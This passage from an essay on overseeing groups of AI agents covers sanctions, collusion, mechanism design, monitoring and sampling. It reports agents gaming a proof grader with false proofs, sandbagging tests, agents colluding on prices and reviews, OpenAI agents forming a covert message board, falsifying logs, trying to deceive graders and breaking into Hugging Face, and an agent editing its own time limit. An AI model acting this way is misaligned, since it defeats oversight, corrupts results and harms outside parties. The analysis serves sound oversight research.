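The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Agents under enforcement received a new notice every round with their status and advice to diversify, while the written prohibition never changed. Giving agents the same notices without fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

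The collusion score also misses one way of keeping prices high. Suppose each firm made 30 units of each product. On the earlier experiment's figures, customers would still pay 70 a unit and each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition. But the score would be 0, because neither firm would specialise or dominate a product. The monitor's check for unusually similar outputs might catch this, but it wouldn't show up in the table's results. Total profit fell by 16% under enforcement, but this doesn't show that prices fell, because the firms were also paying fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. As in the multitask model, agents may shift their effort to things the overseer doesn't measure.

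### When a penalty deters

A sanction deters a self-interested agent if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose colluding is worth 40 a round, as it was for each of the three sellers, and the overseer has a 10% chance of detecting it in any round. The penalty must then be above 400 to deter collusion. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, a penalty above 80 is enough.

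The gain and the chance of detection must be measured over the same period. If the overseer checks only once every ten rounds, the agent will have gained 400 by then, so with a 10% chance of detection the penalty must be above 4,000.

Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence because they reduce the benefit of behaving well. Suppose an agent would gain 40 from colluding, and the overseer penalises 10% of collusive rounds but also 4% of honest ones. Honesty then lowers the chance of a penalty by only six percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 667 to deter collusion. An overseer could respond to poor detection with very large penalties, but these would also fall on honest agents.

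In the market experiment, dividing the market would have raised a firm's profit by about 356 a round, based on the figures above. The lowest fine was 630, which is 35% of the 1,800 profit from a collusive round. That fine would deter a firm only if the monitor caught at least 56% of collusive rounds. If the fine took the whole profit, the monitor would need to catch only 20%.

A penalty can't take more from an agent than it has. If the overseer can take at most 200 from one of the three sellers, the threat of a penalty deters that seller only if the chance of detection is above 20%. Agents may also learn to hide what they do. If hiding halves the chance of detection from 10% to 5%, the necessary penalty doubles to 800. Detection also achieves nothing without enforcement. The next section discusses a group whose members reported cheating but could not enforce the rules.

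### What an agent has to lose

Fines could work in the market experiment because the agents were instructed to maximise profit, and fines reduced it. Software agents have no wages or career to lose, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that agents need neither these nor consciousness to respond to sanctions. A competent agent adapts to obstacles as it pursues a goal, so it will avoid an action if the resulting sanction would make the goal harder to reach.

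The sanction therefore has to affect the agent's goal. Deducting 400 points won't influence an agent instructed to finish a repair by Friday, unless points buy something that the repair needs. Suspending the agent's right to release code for a day will, because it could miss the deadline. But the overseer also wants the repair by Friday, so this sanction harms them both.

A sanction also works only if the agent knows about it when making its decision. A penalty can't deter a new copy that has no record of it. In the market experiment, the notices in every round solved this problem.

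A sanction must also reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty does, and the only way to deter them is to punish both.

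The software agents could resemble either version of the twins. If each cares only about its own task, the head of engineering has to trace a bad release to the agent responsible. If they all just want releases to go out, suspending one achieves little, because another copy can take over its work. The head of engineering would then have to suspend the whole group's right to release, which would give the agents a reason to stop one another's violations but also to help hide them.

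Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and that nobody there remembers them. An overseer can partly make up for this by giving each agent a lasting identity and using its record to decide which work and permissions it receives.

More ambitiously, Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money and computing time, sign contracts and be sued. Agents would need a digital certificate to act on its behalf. If the corporation broke the law, it could lose resources that its goals depended on, so the agents in charge would have reason to obey the law and to be careful about which other agents they gave access to. Corporations that gave access carelessly would tend to run out of money.

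Letting agents hold resources would give them something to lose, but they could also use those resources against people's interests. Arbel and colleagues respond to that kind of objection, but nobody has tested the idea with real companies. For agents inside one company, a simpler method is to give each agent a budget of computing time, shared with any agents it starts, and to reduce the budget after a violation.

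### Designing rules for self-interested agents

Sanctions are one tool of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested choices produce a desired result. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know.

An overseer can use tests to decide how much freedom an agent gets. Agents can understate their ability on these tests but can't overstate it, so a capable agent gains by failing on purpose if the overseer gives weak agents more freedom. Testing works well if more capable agents have aims closer to the overseer's, since the overseer then wants to give them more freedom. Bergemann and colleagues show that if more capable agents have aims further from the overseer's, testing is no better than setting the same limit for every agent.

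In another result, an overseer who can't see the truth uses agents to check one another. The example can be applied to two software agents that review releases. Suppose half of all releases are faulty, exactly one of the agents notices each fault, and both would rather approve everything. The overseer scores each agent's report by comparing it with the other's.

| | Other agent reports no fault | Other agent reports a fault |
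|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports no fault** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports a fault** | 1 | −1 |

An agent that has seen a fault knows that the other agent hasn't, so it expects a score of 1 for reporting the fault and 7/9 for hiding it. An agent that has seen nothing wrong thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other hasn't either. It expects 5/9 for reporting no fault and 1/3 for inventing one. Each agent therefore does best to be honest if the other is honest. Further rewards cancel the agents' preference for approving releases and ensure that they act on the reports.

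However, both agents would score higher if neither ever reported a fault. Each would get 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest. In a single round, this arrangement would fail because an agent could raise its score to 1 by reporting a fault. If the agents review releases together repeatedly, the reasoning about the sellers applies. An agent that broke the arrangement would gain 2/9 once and lose 1/9 in every later round, so the arrangement can last if each agent gives the next round at least two-thirds as much weight as the current one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable outcome, but not that it is the only one, and they leave preventing collusion to future work.

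Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak agent that monitors a stronger one. The monitor can make better use of what it knows about the stronger agent if it can set detailed limits or rewards. But if its aims differ from the overseer's, it will steer the stronger agent towards its own aims, and the overseer may do better by letting it only approve or reject. They then construct a menu of rewards from which even a biased monitor would choose the one the overseer wants, provided the overseer knows roughly how large the bias could be.

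These results depend on strong assumptions. The overseer must commit to the rules in advance, which is hard when a penalty would delay an urgent repair. The scoring method requires the overseer to know what each kind of agent would believe about the others. Rewards must cost nothing and have no limit, so that a forbidden action can have an infinitely bad result for the agent. This is most realistic during training, when rewards are only numbers. For agents already at work, the closest equivalent is blocking the action through permissions. The models also treat an agent's whole course of action as a single choice, but overseers and agents adapt to one another over months.

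Bergemann and colleagues point out that punishing agents by retraining or replacing them removes only the misconduct that the overseer catches. Over repeated rounds, this selection can favour agents that misbehave only when oversight is weak, even if no agent ever planned to deceive anyone.

### What enforcement costs

Rules can also reduce the value of the work without making it safer. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) studied this in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, using a simulation where honest, opportunistic and hostile agents proposed deals to one another. They measured welfare, which reflects what the agents gained, and toxicity, the average probability that an accepted deal was harmful.

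A strict regime taxed deals, audited a quarter of them and froze agents whose deals looked too harmful. Welfare was 40.2% lower under this regime than with no rules, while toxicity was 0.300 in both cases. But the strict scenario also had one more opportunistic agent, one more hostile agent and different payoffs, so the rules may not account for the whole difference in welfare.

The tests that changed one setting at a time are more informative. Raising the tax from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, and toxicity rose slightly. Auditing half of all deals instead of none lowered welfare by about 5% and left toxicity almost unchanged. When Aiersilan and Savitt charged agents for the full expected harm of their deals, welfare fell from 262 to −67, and toxicity stayed at 0.315.

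Toxicity didn't change because most agents followed fixed scripts and couldn't respond to the charge. They made the same deals as before and paid more for them. In a companion simulation that charged for harm but let the standard for accepting deals adapt, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare recovered. The main results therefore show the losses penalties cause when agents don't respond to them. They are weak evidence about language-model agents, which did respond in the market experiment.

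Responsive agents can bring a different problem. If they can work out where a threshold lies, they might learn to stay just below it. Aiersilan and Savitt imitated this with agents scripted to stay just below the level of harm that would get them frozen. Of the seven scenarios they tested, this one produced the highest welfare, at 355, but its toxicity was 0.353.

Before adopting a sanction, the head of engineering could run the software agents in a copy of the system, both with and without the sanction. If suspending agents for skipping tests makes them run the tests, the hours lost to suspensions may be worthwhile. If they skip tests just as often, it would be better to have the release system reject untested code.

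## How groups of AI agents drifted, and how far the human cases explain it

A group can find out that some of its members are cheating and still be unable to stop them. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a case in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, released on 3 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they had set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates, not cheating.

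### A flaw in the grading

The group had 100 agents, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions. Each had the persona of a specialist in a branch of mathematics, and the instructions described them as colleagues at a scientific conference. They had to prove 71 statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The statements ranged from easy exercises to open questions.

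The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for the others to study and locked the problem, so only the first agent to submit an accepted proof got credit. The instructions said that proofs had to be genuine and that anyone who tried to get round the checks would receive nothing.

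The grader could not enforce this. According to the technology site tbreak, it searched each file for forbidden commands, compared the wording of the statement with the original, and confirmed that Lean accepted the file. It did not check what the statement meant, so an agent could keep the wording, change the meaning of the symbols, and prove something trivial.

The agents started at 11:18 and had honestly solved 37 problems by 12:15. Then one of them, prover-theta, found the flaw while working around a fault in how the grader read its answers. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents were looking for good technique, and some of those agents worked out how to exploit the flaw. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false proofs of all 34 remaining problems.

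Nine of the 100 agents exploited the flaw freely, and five more refused at first but then joined in. Another 24 refused and protested. The remaining 62 never noticed it and kept working on real proofs until no problems were left.

Among the agents that noticed, 24 refused to cheat and 14 cheated. The group's results were still worthless for nearly half the problems, because a single false proof closed a problem to everyone. Testing the agents individually beforehand might not have revealed the risk. If 9% of agents would cheat when they had the chance, a test of five agents would find no cheats 62% of the time.

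One of the five converts took the warning about zero credit seriously until it saw the grader accept other agents' false proofs, then decided the warning was a bluff. Another tried to compete with real mathematics but gave up when a cheating agent took a problem from it. Both had read the situation correctly, since nobody was enforcing the rule and honest agents were losing. A written ban did almost as little to prevent collusion in the simulated markets.

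### Protest without power

Prover-beta, one of the 24 protesters, audited the library, told three other agents that the proofs were fake, filed complaints and refused to continue until someone restored the integrity of the work. Another, Prover-rho, confirmed the flaw privately, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board, reported it and left. Others asked the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents proposed a better check to confirm that a proof matched the original statement.

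The complaints went to a feedback address that nobody read until the run was over. The agents could not delete a false proof from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. Paglieri and colleagues blame the institution's design, not the agents' capacity to follow norms. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources, and recommend graduated sanctions, a way to settle disputes, and a say for agents in making the rules.

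They have not tested these remedies, and some could backfire. If agents could delete library entries, for instance, cheats could remove the honest proofs. It would be safer to suspend new credit when several agents complain, until a person has reviewed the complaints. Changing the conditions that rewarded speed might help more. If problems had stayed open after the first accepted proof, honest agents would have had less reason to give up.

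The Next Web points out that the library spread the cheating but also exposed it. Closing the library would have prevented the audit, much as closing the private channel in Anthropic's price-setting market removed the clearest evidence of collusion.

tbreak reports that the same kinds of behaviour appeared in independent runs, so the split was not an accident of one afternoon. But all the agents used one model. One protester also guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems as a test of honesty. If others suspected the same, fewer might protest in ordinary work.

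### Separate agents that became a group

Google DeepMind told its agents to collaborate, but OpenAI intended the agents in its July 2026 incident to work alone. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent worked on one exercise in an isolated environment, but they all obtained software from the same internal store and could see traces of one another there. They began leaving messages in the store, formed a group, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

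In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation carried out with the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found in about 1,300 agents' records during six days at OpenAI.

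| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file of its own to the store, the first known case |
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves the first message, asking for a missing file |
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Staff following up an alert learn that agents are using the store as a message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
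| July 5–6 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the store offline and replaces it, which erases the messages |
| July 8 | Agents begin communicating through the new store |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it with Hugging Face and starts containment |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

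The main message board in July began when an agent given an impossible exercise asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on it. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

The group soon divided its labour. About ten hours after the board began, the founder gave its notes to a new agent that had the same exercise and a much larger computing budget. The new agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents claimed projects and could ask others to hold off or veto a plan. After some confusion about who had posted what, a few started signing their messages cryptographically. These arrangements did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and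 went ahead when none replied.

Much of the group's effort was due to a false belief. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any of their exercises, but they believed that a grader would read their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the grader they imagined. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about how this grader worked.

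### The conditions behind the attack

The exercises the group talked about are the strongest clue to why it formed. OpenAI's tests contained 898 exercises, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the total but 93% of the exercises that came up on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

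Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30–40% of the exercises are impossible. This estimate probably measures something different from OpenAI's figure, which counts exercises for which no model had produced a correct answer. Wijk and colleagues call an exercise impossible if the weakness it specifies cannot be exploited, though an agent might still reach the answer another way.

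The agents also had nothing to gain by stopping and saying that an exercise could not be done, since neither report describes any credit for showing this. OpenAI found that the agents rarely abandoned an exercise, and that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to test the limits of their environment and find the board.

Removing the broken exercises would have helped, but an overseer often does not know which tasks are impossible. The head of engineering in the earlier example may not know that a bug comes from an outside supplier's code and that none of the 100 software agents can fix it. A stopping rule would let those agents return the task, but they would have little reason to do so unless a report with evidence that they could not fix the bug counted as a good result. Some agents might then give up too early. The head of engineering could measure how often this happens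 by including a few bugs that people have already fixed.

OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate by sharing work through an official tool. After the incident, the company searched its training records and found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels when the tool was unavailable, and that training had then reinforced the habit. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Training had also rewarded some agents for getting round the limits of their tasks.

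This helps explain why erasing the messages on July 6 achieved so little. The model behind most of the attack had been in training while the earlier board existed, so new copies could have learned the habit of looking for one another without reading any of the old messages.

OpenAI's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs through public code repositories. But Anthropic probably trains its models to work together too. In another case, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German message board while retrieving information from the web.

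Once agents joined the board, they took on goals from one another. Of 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. One reasoned that the attack was outside its task but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Others risked failing their own exercises to run experiments for the group, and one of them wrote that it should "obey collective".

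Few agents joined only out of loyalty. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers, with many in more than one category. Most therefore expected the attack to help with their own exercises. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so its members may have been unusually easy to persuade.

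### Where the two reports disagree

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises, but in the independent investigation, about 60% of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand or reach the grader, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Keeping solutions out of reach would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but agents trying to understand the grader would still have a reason to search.

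The reports also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records OpenAI gave them, though all seemed to be small, obvious tests. The two accounts seem incompatible unless they describe different records.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the claims about motives. The records were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents using GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, a model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the group. These reading agents made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report before publication, although the investigators say the cuts removed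 nothing important to their conclusions.

### The same exercises under customer settings

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily agents compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold under the settings it uses for customers. These settings are the model's standing instructions and its harness, the software that connects it to its tools. The report gives this result for ChatGPT and, as a preliminary finding, for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

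This is the best evidence from the incident that an overseer can change agents' behaviour by changing their surroundings. The exercises, including the impossible ones, stayed the same. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so the result does not show which mattered. The claim that the tendency "can" fall by that much suggests a best case rather than an average. The model that led the attack may not have been tested, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use.

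A change in the average agent is also weak evidence of how a group will behave. Suppose one agent in 100 would compromise infrastructure under the research settings, and one in 10,000 under the customer settings. Among 10,000 agents, switching to the customer settings reduces the expected number that would do so from 100 to one, but there is still a 63% chance that at least one would. In July, one agent's request for help started the main board, and one agent's discovery drew hundreds of others into the attack.

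The customer settings might also make agents less willing to follow such a lead, which would keep the group small. The published result does not show whether they do, but OpenAI could test this by placing a message from a supposed peer where agents will see it and counting how many respond under each setting.

### What the agents shared with groups of people

Commentators disagree about how humanlike the group was. Michael Morris (2026), who studies how groups form norms, argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that it was a tribe. In his view, the agents went within days through the stages by which human cultures developed, from imitating peers to making sacrifices and building institutions. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) objects to talk of AI "civilizations" and calls the real explanation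 of the "swarm" "relatively mundane".

Both could be right, since agents in the naming game developed shared conventions with only a memory of five rounds. But Morris's account depends on how organised the agents were, and Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI summaries may have exaggerated this.

An overseer can recognise some of the agents' behaviour from human groups without deciding whether the agents were a tribe. New workers at the circuit-board factory learned from their teammates what "commitment" required. The converts in the mathematics experiment learned from the library how much the ban on cheating mattered in practice. Members of both groups treated their colleagues' behaviour as better evidence of the real rules than anything management had written.

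Objections from inside the group also failed in both AI cases. The mathematics agents protested loudly, but the organisers were not listening. In OpenAI's group, hardly any agents objected to the attack. One refused to join because the activity was malicious, and another avoided the most damaging steps but carried on with the rest. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some thought it was not their job, some saw no way to do it, and some posted on the message board instead.

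Yet the group could restrain its members. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a person outside the exercise, and the first agent obeyed. The agents therefore had ethical objections and a procedure for acting on them, but very few applied either to the attack as a whole. The Hawthorne wiremen similarly enforced their own limits strictly while ignoring the company's.

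Several differences could explain why a quarter of the mathematics agents protested and so few of OpenAI's did. The two groups used different models with different training. The mathematics agents had official channels and an address for complaints, whereas OpenAI's met on a hidden board that attracted agents already looking for a way round the rules. Each false proof also took a problem away from an honest agent, which gave that agent a reason to protest, but the attack on Hugging Face did not harm the other agents. An experimenter could separate these explanations by putting the same model in both situations.

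### What was different

The agents changed much faster than people. The self-managing teams at Topeka and the circuit-board factory changed over years, while the mathematics group of agents went from honest work to a full set of false results in under half an hour.

Copying accounts for much of this speed. A wireman who moved to another department would have had to teach his new colleagues the limit on output and persuade them to keep it, but an agent can take a working method from a library and use it immediately. When the founder of OpenAI's message board handed over its notes, its successor could continue the research at once. Training can spread a habit even to agents that have never had contact with the group.

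The effects of having nearly identical members were less predictable. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used the same internal model, and they largely acted together. The mathematics agents were also copies of one model with the same core instructions, but they had different personas and had read different things, and they divided into cheats, converts, protesters and agents that noticed nothing. An overseer therefore cannot assume that copies will respond to a situation the same way.

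OpenAI's agents had only a score and their remaining computing budget at stake, whereas the wiremen had wages, careers and lasting reputations. Agents with little budget left, or no hope of passing, had almost nothing to lose, and other agents recruited them for experiments likely to end their runs. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others.

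These agents kept cooperating even though they had no future. Economic theory would predict that they would stop, like sellers who know that the current round is the last. Threatening an agent's own task would probably not deter one that is willing to sacrifice the task for the group. Like the twins who are content as long as either gets what she wants, such agents might respond only to a penalty that affects them all.

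### Which human findings carry over

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, argue that designers should borrow from research on human organisations but adapt it to machines. They call an organisational principle constructive if a system performs better on average with it than without it:

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

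Here S is the system, H is the new principle, H₀ is the one it replaces, and R is the measure of performance. The definition's usefulness depends on how well R measures performance. For example, sharing every accepted proof helped the mathematics group get from 37 solutions to 71 by the grader's count, but the number of genuine proofs stayed at 37.

Xian and colleagues also conclude that a system of agents cannot simply adopt the structure of the human organisation it imitates. In a company, incentives come from contracts, the visibility of the work, and the balance of risk and reward, while an agent's incentives come from the rewards people specify when they design or use it. Agents can also share a long-term memory, which has no exact human equivalent, and they may not keep to their roles during a long exchange.

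The paper considers organisational ideas suitable for small groups of agents with a well-defined power structure. Neither group here fits that description, since one had 100 agents of equal rank and the other was not meant to exist. The paper predates both cases and reports no experiments of its own, so the judgements in this table rest mainly on the two incidents.

| Finding about people | Does it hold for agents? | Reason |
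|---|---|---|
| Members learn the real rules from colleagues | Yes | Converts cheated after seeing false proofs succeed |
| Members hide things from managers they fear | Partly | OpenAI's agents often tried to deceive graders but rarely reasoned about deceiving people |
| Pay and job security shape a group's norms | Only by analogy | Scores and training take their place, and the overseer may control neither |
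| Replacing members weakens a group's habits | Not reliably | New copies may have learned the same habits in training |
| Good design matters more than good coaching | Unknown | Neither case compared designs or coaching |

Xian and colleagues suggest one human model that fits the mathematics case well. Organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents keep looking for small failures, and in a crisis they defer to whoever knows most, whatever that person's rank. They note that applying this to agents would mean every agent had to check for failures, which would require more capable agents. In the mathematics group, 62 of the 100 agents noticed nothing. Prover-beta did notice, and knew more about the state of the library than the organisers, but the system gave nobody a reason to defer to it.

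## What the overseer must still watch, approve and be able to stop

The mathematics agents sent their complaints to an address that nobody read until the run was over. Any of the conditions described so far, from the wording of a goal to a fine for collusion, can stop working. An overseer who no longer approves every action still has to notice when this happens and change the condition in time. The overseer also has to keep the few decisions that would be dangerous to leave to the agents.

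### Control as a loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a shepherd with a good dog controls a flock without directing each sheep, but still has to watch where the flock goes.

Control over time works as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off, then reads the temperature again to include the effect. Under indirect control, the head of engineering sets the conditions, observes what the 100 software agents do, compares it with the aim and adjusts the conditions. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that influences its drivers through rules and bonuses but leaves the driving to them.

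The loop can fail at any step. An overseer who reads only the agents' official messages will miss anything they write elsewhere. In the same way, a bus company that uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut may overlook older passengers, who are less likely to use the app. Information that was accurate when it was collected can also be out of date by the time the overseer uses it.

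Even with good information, the overseer may misjudge what an adjustment will do. For example, punishing agents for failed tests might lead them to write easier tests. The failure rate would then fall, and the overseer might conclude that the punishment had worked. Chin and colleagues cite Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's theorem that a good regulator must contain a model of whatever it regulates. Here, the head of engineering would need to know what the agents do when a test is hard to pass.

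The overseer also has to watch the conditions the group works under. In the human groups, training lapsed and pay rules changed while managers looked at output. With agents, a program can do much of this checking. Every few minutes it can confirm that nobody has edited the goals, that permissions match the approved list, and that the release system still requires two approvals.

### Having enough responses

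In 1956, the cyberneticist Ashby proposed the law of requisite variety, which is roughly that a controller needs as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to correct. Suppose 12 faults can disturb a group, and any given response leads to a different result for each fault. An overseer with R responses can then reduce the number of possible results to 12/R at best, so three responses leave at least four possible results. The overseer needs 12 responses to make every fault end in the one result they want.

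The software agents might misread a goal, use a leaked password, flood the test queue, or copy a bad habit from shared notes. To correct these faults, an overseer needs to be able to clarify the goal, change the password, set a quota, and rewrite the notes, as well as stop the group. Stopping the group has much the same effect whatever the fault, so it is useful when nobody understands what is going wrong, but it also halts the group's work.

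An overseer may also have responses on paper that nobody would use. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. A powerful heater may not provide enough heat in a blizzard if it is set never to run at full power. Similarly, the right to suspend any agent is of little use if the company would never accept a suspension just before a product launch.

Ashby's law is also a reason to leave agents some freedom. They can correct many faults themselves, as the rotating miners in Durham did, so the overseer needs responses only for the rest. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which rules that keep members closer to the overseer's aims often remove some of the corrections those members could have made.

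Nobody can list every disturbance in advance, so the law can't show that an overseer has enough responses, but it can help find gaps. For example, the head of engineering could review past incidents, at this company and elsewhere, and ask who would be able to make the necessary correction in each case.

The correction also has to come soon enough. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that takes one reading a year can't keep a room at the right temperature, however good the heating is.

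### What a sample can reveal

Suppose 2% of the software agents' outputs are deviant, meaning that they conflict with the overseer's aim, and a reviewer checks a random sample of 50. The probability that the sample contains at least one deviant output is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

So the reviewer has about a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. Rarer problems need much larger samples.

| Share of outputs that are deviant | Chance that a sample of 50 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
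|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

A clean sample is weak reassurance. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 50 outputs, 5% of all outputs could still be faulty. Sampling suits frequent, minor faults, such as untidy code, but is a poor defence against a rare disaster. If one output in 1,000 sends customers' data outside the company, a customer will probably report the leak before sampling catches it.

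The sample has to be random across the whole group. If two of the 100 agents produce all the deviant outputs, a reviewer who picks one agent at random and reads 50 of its outputs has only a 2% chance of picking a deviant agent. The reviewer also has to recognise deviant outputs. If they recognise only half, a deviant share of 2% is as hard to find as a fully recognised share of 1%, and the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of 50 falls from 64% to 39%.

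### When the review comes too late

Now suppose one agent discovers a way to skip the tests, and the number of agents using it doubles every four minutes. After t minutes, the number is:

2^(t/4)

After 24 minutes, 64 agents are skipping the tests. In a group of 100, the spread would slow as fewer agents were left to copy the trick, but a daily review would almost certainly come too late to contain it. The mathematics agents spoiled all their remaining problems in only 27 minutes.

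The relevant delay runs from the first case until the correction takes effect. If the head of engineering checks every ten minutes and needs another ten to decide what to do, the habit could reach 32 agents. If a program checks every minute and a person decides within five, it reaches about three.

Sampling is least effective in these early minutes. While only one agent in 100 has the habit, at most about 1% of the group's outputs show it, and a sample of 50 outputs will probably miss it. By the time 64 agents have it, almost any sample will reveal it, but most of the damage may already have happened. For behaviour that can spread, an overseer needs an automatic check on every action, even a crude one. For example, the release system could count how many agents have released code without running the tests and raise an alarm when the count reaches two.

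A crude check can detect only what someone thought to look for. A broader alarm might go off whenever several agents start doing the same unfamiliar thing within a few minutes. It would also go off for useful discoveries, so someone would have to investigate each alarm.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

How well people recognise an agent's mistakes is partly an empirical question. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, is based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way other scientists would accept.

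In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so its answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they audited the agent's steps.

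Auditing of this kind takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents were asked which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is no substitute, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

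Monitoring an agent while it works adds time pressure, so the lead researcher chose a few revealing signs to check. When an agent had to classify a fly's leg movements, he looked at a graph of the fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong.

Work that shows good signs can still contain a serious error. For example, some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program would run normally and the graph would look plausible.

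Steering an agent in advance means setting its limits and giving it guidance. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much guidance to give. A short prompt left the agent to guess at the method, while a long one supplied intermediate steps and ready-made functions, so the scientists had already done much of the thinking. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but cost less to run. Limits can fail if the agent can change them. Passi and Singh describe a research system from the company Sakana AI that exceeded its time limit and then tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

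Passi and Singh conclude that the power to intervene is of little use to people who don't know enough about the agent, can't see what it is doing, or can't direct it. They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people stop expecting mistakes. The fieldwork covers one laboratory that tested agents on prepared tasks, so it can't show how often such errors occur when 100 agents work together. But in the fruit fly case, a reviewer who compared only the final answers with the accepted range would have missed the error, however large the sample.

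### Whether anyone can be held responsible

Passi and Singh warn that a person with nominal oversight can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a stronger claim. They argue that once agents are autonomous enough, no fair way of dividing responsibility among individuals exists. They require four things of a fair division:

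- Only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one participant bears a significant share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

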